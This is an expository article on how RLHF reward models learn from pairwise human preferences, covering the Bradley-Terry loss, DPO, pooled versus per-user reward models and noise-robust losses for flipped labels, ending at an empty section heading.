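# Binary Comparisons, Graded Scores and Per-User Reward Models in RLHF

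## How a reward model is learned from choices between two responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down a formula for what they want. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful email, but most people who see two drafts can say which they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Developers then tune the language model towards responses that score highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers pool the choices of many crowdworkers and train one reward model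 to represent everyone's preferences.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the method before it was applied to language models. People compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from these comparisons instead of a programmed score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with people picking the best of four responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022, and then ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with nearly the same methods. Today RLHF is one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

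### The pipeline in practice

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the steps well in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for the later steps.

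For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each task yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. To make the reward model, the team removed the supervised model's final layer, which predicts words, and trained the result to output a single number. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together.

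The last step needs no new human labels. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from the supervised model, which serves as the reference model. Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

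### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how the two are connected. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo first published it in 1928, for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. For language models it reads

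$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_A and y_B are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is the reward of response y. The left-hand side is the probability that a person chooses y_A over y_B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% when y_A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

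The assumption implies, for instance, that odds multiply, so if people choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. Real choices may not follow this rule. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one from the normal distribution, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

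One justification for the Bradley-Terry formula comes from the study of consumer choice. Suppose a person perceives the reward of each response plus some random error, and picks the response with the larger total. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the formula exactly.

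Training then means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

D is the set of comparisons, y_w is the winning response, y_l is the losing response, φ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, and 𝔼 is an average over D. A pair's loss is 0.69 when both responses have the same score, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

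A chess player meets many opponents, but a response in typical reward-model data appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such data with a chatbot leaderboard that has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. The method can still work because the reward model takes the text as input, so it can score a new response by its similarity to old ones.

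The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves it unchanged. Rewards of 5 and 3 fit the data as well as 105 and 103. Because the amount can differ from prompt to prompt, a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for tax advice is no evidence that people liked the poem more. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero.

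The data determine the gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt, measured in log odds. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response is preferred at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably a response is preferred, not necessarily how much better anyone finds it.

### From rewards to a tuned language model

The reinforcement learning step looks for the language model π that maximises

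$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π generates. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β is the penalty weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers.

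This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy (the field's word for the model under training) starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. A constant added to every reward on a prompt cancels here too. A small β magnifies reward gaps, because the formula divides by it before taking the exponential.

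Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run this solution backwards and write the reward in terms of the policy. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself. That is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

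with θ for the parameters of the language model. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the reference model, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, though, and normally the pooled data as well. Dropping the separate reward model does nothing about differences between people.

### Binary, graded, ordinal and cardinal feedback

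Everything above uses binary labels, which record which of two responses the annotator chose but not by how much. Annotation screens often collect graded labels, which also record degree. Lambert describes a 5-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an 8-point version that rules out ties. Other screens collect a rating of a single response, from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent. The thumbs-up button in a chat product collects a different kind of label, a judgment of one response with no comparison to another. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce graded labels to a winner and a loser before training.

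Economists draw a related distinction between ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, such as A over B over C, and cardinal feedback, which also gives the size of each step, so that one can say the step from C to B is twice as large as the step from B to A. Binary labels and rankings are ordinal. Graded labels are harder to classify. "Much better" outranks "slightly better", but one annotator may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better", and the step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Treating graded labels as cardinal therefore requires a further assumption.

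The reward model outputs scores that look cardinal, even though its training data is ordinal, recording only which of two responses a labeler preferred. This is possible only because the Bradley-Terry model converts how often labelers prefer one response to another into the size of the gap between their scores. That conversion matters a good deal when labelers disagree.

### What pooled training learns when people differ

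Take one prompt and two responses, A and B. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A and would choose it every time, while the other 40% would choose B every time. The developer asks a large random sample, one question each, and pools the answers. Write Δ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -0.6\,\ln\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\,\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss has slope σ(Δ) − 0.6, so it is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.6. That gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

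If the population instead consists of identical people who waver, each choosing A 60% of the time, the pool still contains 60% votes for A, the loss is the same function, and the fitted gap is still 0.41. We therefore cannot tell from pooled labels of this kind which population produced them. The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived for either kind of population. The consumer-choice derivation assumes that each person's choices are random. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from annotators who never waver, each with a fixed personal bias, so the only randomness is in who gets the question.

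In the divided population, the reward gap of 0.41 describes the split between people who always pick A and people who always pick B. No individual has that gap, because in Bradley-Terry terms someone who always picks the same response has an infinite gap in its favour. In real data, a single pair rarely collects enough labels to show such a split, but the same averaging happens across similar prompts, for example when some people want short answers and others want long ones.

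The language model is then trained to increase this reward. If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy favours A by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so it writes A about 98% of the time. Its output would match the 60/40 split only with β = 1. Smaller weights increase the share of A. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in its PPO experiments, and 0.0325 with larger reward models. At 0.05, the share of A in this example passes 99.9%. These last figures may not carry over to a real training run, because reward models differ in the spread of their scores and training may not reach the optimum.

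If everyone wavers and A really is the better response, producing A 98% of the time is a fine result. In the divided population, a member of the minority gets the response they want about one time in sixty. But a policy that does not know who is asking can give people their preferred response at most 60% of the time on average. This policy does so 59.7% of the time, while one that mirrored the 60/40 split would manage 52%. Doing better than 60% requires knowing something about the user, because a shared reward model captures a group tendency rather than any individual's preferences.

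Binary labels also don't record how strongly each person prefers a response. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth five units more than A to each person in the minority. B has the higher average value, but the labels are still 60/40 and the policy still produces A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that with more than two responses and differing users, the Bradley-Terry fit tends towards a Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they beat the others, instead of towards average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a result that average utility cannot be recovered from one comparison per user.

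The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so most pairs have no second label to check against the first. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target where labelers disagree. For example, they suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences might deserve more weight.

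## The case for binary choices and one shared reward model

Defenders of the usual RLHF setup claim that binary labels are good data and that a single reward model for everyone is a good target. A developer could accept either claim without the other, for example by fitting per-user reward models to binary labels.

### Why researchers asked people to compare

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose the better clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them.

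The team also tested whether comparisons make learning harder, replacing people with a program that had access to the true reward. The program either picked the better clip or gave each clip's exact total reward. On simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the exact scores contained more information. The team thought this was probably because rewards varied widely in size, which made exact numbers hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Because the program made no mistakes, the experiment did not measure human consistency.

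In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 participants in each. Some participants gave a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and said which had the larger number. The team then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons so it could count errors the same way for both groups.

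| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
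| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items worked better on every task. But on the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's responses (taglines and search results), the error rates differed by only 2 and 5 percentage points. Neither task has a right answer, so "error" there means how often participants disagreed with each other. The times are for a whole task, and participants who saw items in pairs may have had fewer answers to give.

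Comparisons help partly because differences in annotators' strictness cancel. Suppose annotator j gives response y the rating a_j r(y) + b_j, where r(y) is the response's reward, b_j is the annotator's generosity, and a_j > 0 is how widely they spread their ratings. A strict annotator's 3 may then mean the same as a generous annotator's 5. When one person compares two responses, b_j cancels and a_j doesn't affect which response they prefer. Any other personal scale that gives better responses higher numbers also leaves the preference unchanged.

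Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though. Shah and colleagues converted scores into comparisons within each participant's own answers, which removes any consistent strictness, and scoring still did worse. They suggest that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

A binary label holds at most one bit of information, so it has to be less noisy than a score to be worth collecting. Shah and colleagues showed that with d items and n answers, the best guaranteed average squared error from scores is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a score. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but with the comparison noise in place of σ² and a different constant, so which method is better depends on the noise, however much data is collected. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual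 Bandit Problems*, similarly found that comparisons are better for learning a policy when bias in the ratings is extreme, but have no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and uncertain. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how noisy and biased people's comparisons are relative to their scores, which could differ from task to task.

### What noisy choices can recover

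The main objection to binary labels is that they don't record how much better one option is than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The system can't tell whether the risk is worth taking if it has only the order of the outcomes.

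Defenders can reply that binary choices still measure degree, through how often people choose each response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, then 100 choices between them give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.23, and 10,000 choices reduce it to about 0.02. This works because annotators sometimes choose B. If they always chose A, their choices would show that A is better, but not by how much.

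Annotators' wavering can even give more weight to those who care more. In the earlier example, A won 60/40 although the majority preferred it by only one unit and the minority preferred B by five. If each person's choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority choose A 73% of the time and the minority less than 1%. A then gets only 44% of the votes, and the pooled reward model scores B higher, which matches B's higher average value. This works only if people who care more are also more consistent, but an annotator may be consistent merely because they are careful.

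Kaufmann and colleagues point out that with a single label per pair, as in most real data, an unconstrained fit could push the reward gap towards infinity. Neural networks avoid this because they tend to give similar responses similar scores. In the team's simulations, where they knew the true gaps, Bradley-Terry reward models learned something about gap sizes, but the team warns that this information can be weak and noisy. Sun and colleagues proved that the fitted gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the choice model is right and the true reward varies smoothly. Gaps are hardest to measure between responses of very different quality, because a choice probability near 100% barely changes as the gap grows. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the fit may not recover people's actual choice probabilities if their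 choices lack the structure that Bradley-Terry assumes.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also offer a defence that does not require accurate gaps between scores. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks every pair of responses in the same order as the true reward. An order-consistent model is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

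They assume that annotators pick the truly better response with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the reward gap grows. Suppose the reward model agrees with the annotators on at least a share 1 − δε of pairs, for some ε below 0.15. Suppose also that on all but a share κ of pairs, the annotators are right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the reward model orders a pair correctly}] \;\geq\; 1 - 4\epsilon - \kappa - \delta$$

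These conditions are demanding. With ε, δ and κ all at 0.05, the reward model must match the annotators 99.75% of the time, the annotators must be at least 97.3% reliable on 95% of pairs, and the guarantee is still only 70%. A reward model can't predict random mistakes, so the annotators would have to make almost none. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which is far too low. The theorem shows that learning the order from choices is possible in principle, but it doesn't cover ordinary data.

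If a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, it doesn't have to use Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues propose splitting up the pairs, labeling each preferred response 1 and each rejected response 0, and training a classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and response. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to be preferred to a random alternative, and its log odds serve as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

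The team compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. They simulated annotators by adding errors to the choices of an existing reward model, which they treated as the truth. They judged each trained reward model by the response it ranked highest out of 500. The classifier usually did better, and its performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The simulated annotators all shared one underlying taste, so the results provide little evidence about lasting disagreement. Choosing the best of 500 responses also favors this theory, because the choice depends only on their order.

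Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order. Suppose two reward models both score A above B, one by 1 and the other by 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to produce A or B, the best policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce A as B under the first reward model, and about 2.7 times as likely under the second. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states the general rule that rewards with the same order lead to the same policies without the penalty, but generally not with it.

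Another problem, identified by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write. They proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores falls; a thousandfold drop makes it ten times longer. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly can therefore improve a language model more slowly than a less accurate one does. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with this.

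This is evidence against the idea that only order matters, but much weaker evidence against binary labels, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to binary labels also produces gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can separate one language model's likely responses well and another's badly, so graded labels alone would not guarantee enough separation either.

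### What one model does with disagreement

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, offers one test of whether a reward model that pools people's labels is worth training on when the labels are good but people disagree. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and it seems reasonable to want the reward model to score it highest. Earlier work had shown that Bradley-Terry training can fail to do this. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it succeeds when each pair has one binary label, which is the usual situation. When a pair has several labels, they recommend training on the majority choice alone.

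In that theorem, however, the majority for each pair is a single person's label. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and a different random person labels each pair, A wins both labels only 36% of the time. Taking a majority vote among many labelers would fix this, but at a much higher cost. There may also be no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

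With many labels per pair, Bradley-Terry training behaves like a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes that rule as favouring consensus and smoothing over sharp disagreement, and defenders of a shared model can treat this as a merit. Say 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, but almost half the population likes it least. The Borda count selects B, which everyone ranks first or second. For a product with one default behaviour, B looks like the better choice.

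*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) borrowed a measure from voting theory called distortion, which compares the average utility a method achieves with the best achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at ICML in 2026, finds that RLHF comes close to the best when the responses people compare come from the same distribution as the output of the model before RLHF. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. So diversity among users does not by itself make RLHF fail.

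### Practical reasons to keep one model

The most obvious reason to share one reward model is that a single user supplies too little data. Sun and colleagues trained their reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. At five comparisons a day, one user would need almost three years to make 5,000 and about 22 years to make 40,000. With pooled data, every parameter in the model can be trained on all users' choices.

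Advocates of personal models answer that developers don't have to train each user's model from scratch. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several methods that describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on features that all users share. Estimating ten weights takes far less data than training a network. But developers still need pooled data to learn the features, and a user whose tastes the features don't capture gains little.

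A second reason to share one reward model is that some standards apply to everyone, since a wrong drug dose is wrong for every user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labelers may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and a reward model fitted to one such person would learn to do the same. Pooling many people's judgments reduces the effect of one person's biases, but not of biases that most annotators share, such as a liking for long answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that personalisation could add up to 20% safety misalignment. That is a worst case, and a developer could keep shared rules for safety and accuracy while personalising style. But style and safety can't always be separated, since a user who likes short answers may get one that leaves out a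 warning.

A single reward model is also easier to audit. The developer can run one set of tests on each new version, whereas with a million personal models it might never find a fault that affects one user. This advantage was mostly theoretical in 2023, when Lambert and colleagues complained that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. A shared model is also better for privacy because it needs no information about who is asking, while a personal one needs a record or summary of the user's choices, which might reveal their politics or health.

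The main objection to a shared target is that someone has to decide whose preferences go into the pool, and people outside the majority may lose out every time. Xiao and colleagues themselves found that RLHF fails a test they call group preference matching, which requires fairness across subgroups. Defenders can reply that a shared reward model still takes the prompt as input. If a user asks for a short answer, annotators can favour short answers to that prompt, and the reward model can learn to score them higher. The 60% ceiling in the earlier example applies only to differences that the prompt leaves out. The strength of this reply depends on how often users know what they want and say so in the prompt.

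## The case for treating disagreement as label error and correcting it

When two annotators choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback as sources of wrong labels. If most disagreement comes from such errors, a single shared reward model is still the right target, and the developer's job is to recover what careful annotators would have chosen. Several research groups have tried to do this by changing the training loss, without collecting new labels.

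### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose an annotator's considered choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, but with probability e the dataset records the opposite choice. Call e the flip rate, and assume for now that it is below one half and the same for every pair. If p is the probability that a careful annotator picks A, the share of recorded labels that favour A is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

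With a uniform flip rate of e = 0.2, a response that careful annotators would pick 90% of the time gets 74% of the recorded labels. Ordinary training then fits a reward gap of 1.05, when the true gap is 2.20. The preferred response still gets the higher reward, because uniform flips at this rate don't reverse a majority. Large gaps shrink the most, because the recorded share can't go above 80%.

One response is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Write L(chosen, rejected) for the usual loss on a recorded pair and L(rejected, chosen) for the loss with the pair reversed. The cDPO loss is

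$$(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) + e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})$$

Smoothing turns each label into a soft label. With e = 0.2, the training target is an 80% chance that the recorded winner is better, which keeps the model's predictions from approaching 100% for any pair. But smoothing in effect flips the labels a second time rather than undoing the original flips. In the example above, it lowers the target from 74% to 64% and the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.59, which is further from the truth.

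Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the sign of the second term and rescaled the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, let L₊ be the usual loss with the pair in its true order and L₋ the loss with the order reversed. The label is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the expected loss is

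$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)L_+ - eL_-}{1-2e} \;+\; e\,\frac{(1-e)L_- - eL_+}{1-2e} \;=\; \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L_+}{1-2e} \;=\; L_+$$

The two L₋ terms cancel, and (1−e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. So on average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

With e = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 on the recorded order and −0.33 on the reverse. Take a pair whose true winner leads by 2, which gives a clean loss of 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong, and these average to 0.13. At e = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, and the two values are −3.87 and 6.13. The average is still 0.13, but any one label is now a very poor guide to it. The variance is

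$$\frac{e(1-e)\,(L_+ - L_-)^2}{(1-2e)^2}$$

which grows without limit as e approaches 0.5, where labels carry no information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1−2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

The negative weight also lets the loss fall without limit. At e = 0.2, once the recorded winner is well ahead, each further unit of lead lowers the loss by about a third of a unit. If each pair appears only once in the data, a flexible network can therefore keep reducing its training loss by widening the recorded winner's lead on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. The theory avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

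In its main experiment, the team trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the ground truth and reversing 40% of the training labels at random. Average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also averaged 0.99. With a separate reward model and PPO, average reward was 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.78 with the ordinary one.

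### Flips that depend on the example

A uniform flip rate is hard to believe, since two long and similar answers are easier to confuse than a good answer and a terrible one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give every pair its own flip probability. They assume that people first choose according to Bradley-Terry, and that distraction or tampering then reverses some choices, at a rate that depends on the pair. A small logistic regression predicts this rate from the responses' length, how improbable the language model finds their text, and the rewards the model currently gives them. The loss on a pair is

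$$-\ln\big[(1-e_x)\,p + e_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where p is now the model's probability for the recorded choice and e_x is the pair's estimated flip rate. A pair with e_x = 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the pair trains the model towards the response that the annotator rejected.

The language model and the flip predictor learn in turns, which is somewhat circular. The team's proof that the method recovers clean preferences needs accurate flip rates, and its proof that the flip predictor converges needs accurate preferences. In practice, the team trains the flip predictor first, using what the language model has learned early in training. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, this warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

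Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from a single flip rate and derive the loss

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

where Δ is the recorded winner's lead in reward. Despite appearances, this is the loss of Xu and colleagues with the same e for every pair, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had also written it down, and objected that its average on noisy labels differs from the clean loss. That is true, but with unlimited data and the right e, the loss is still lowest at the clean probabilities. It also can't fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway problem of robust DPO.

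Wang and colleagues also claim that setting e too high does no harm, so a developer who suspects a flip rate between 10% and 30% can use 30%. But their proof assumes that every careful annotator would make the same choice. If careful annotators would instead pick A 70% of the time and the true flip rate is 10%, the recorded share for A is 66%. A developer who assumes 30% flips will then recover a preference of 90%, and assuming 40% makes the model treat A as certain to win.

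Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating e at all. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(z)). If a reward model's average loss on clean labels is R, its average loss on noisy ones is

$$(1-e)\,R + e\,(K - R) = (1-2e)\,R + eK$$

For any flip rate e below one half, the reward model that is best on clean labels is therefore also best on noisy ones. The flip rate can depend on which response appears first on the screen but not on the content of the pair, and the team acknowledges that real flips often depend on content.

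However, symmetric losses recover only the order of responses. The sigmoid loss is lowest when A's lead is infinite, whether 60% or 99% of labels favour A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough to improve on the reference model, but the size of reward gaps still affects the result of training with a KL penalty, as explained in the previous section.

The losses differ most in how they treat a label to which the model assigns a low probability. The table uses the slope of each loss to show how strongly a pair pushes the model towards the recorded winner when e = 0.2.

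| Loss | Model gives the recorded choice 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Xu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

DPO and robust DPO give the most weight to the labels that the model assigns the lowest probability, while the losses in the last two rows almost ignore them. Ignoring these labels helps if the model is right and the annotator was careless, but if the model is wrong, training loses the labels that could have corrected it. It can also erase a minority's preferences in the same way.

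### Results at stated flip rates

The next table gives results with 0%, 20% and 40% of training labels deliberately flipped. The first row shows how often the model picked the better response on a clean test set. The other rows show how often an AI judge preferred the trained system's responses to a baseline's. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Ordinary loss: 0% | 20% | 40% | Corrected loss: 0% | 20% | 40% |
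|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback, sigmoid loss | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue, DPO version | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries, reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

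The corrections recover much of the performance lost when labels are artificially flipped, but the size of that loss varies a good deal. Nishimori and colleagues found that flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's performance by only about five points. On another dataset, Xu and colleagues found that flipping 10% cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%.

Robust DPO has had mixed results since its original paper. Wang and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 15 points on dialogue and 21 on summaries when 40% of the preference labels were flipped. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate and found almost no difference from DPO. When Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the example, its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell to 47.7% at a 40% flip rate, which is worse than guessing.

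The evidence is weaker in the 0% columns, which are the most relevant to a developer because their labels contain only the errors they came with. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy by five points on UltraFeedback, but the resulting model's win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. Wang and colleagues report a large gain on summaries, from 72.2% with DPO to 86.3%. But IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and doesn't account for flipped labels, reached 86.5% on the same data. A better score on real labels therefore doesn't prove that the loss corrected mistaken labels, since it may only have stopped DPO from overfitting.

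### When the flips follow a pattern

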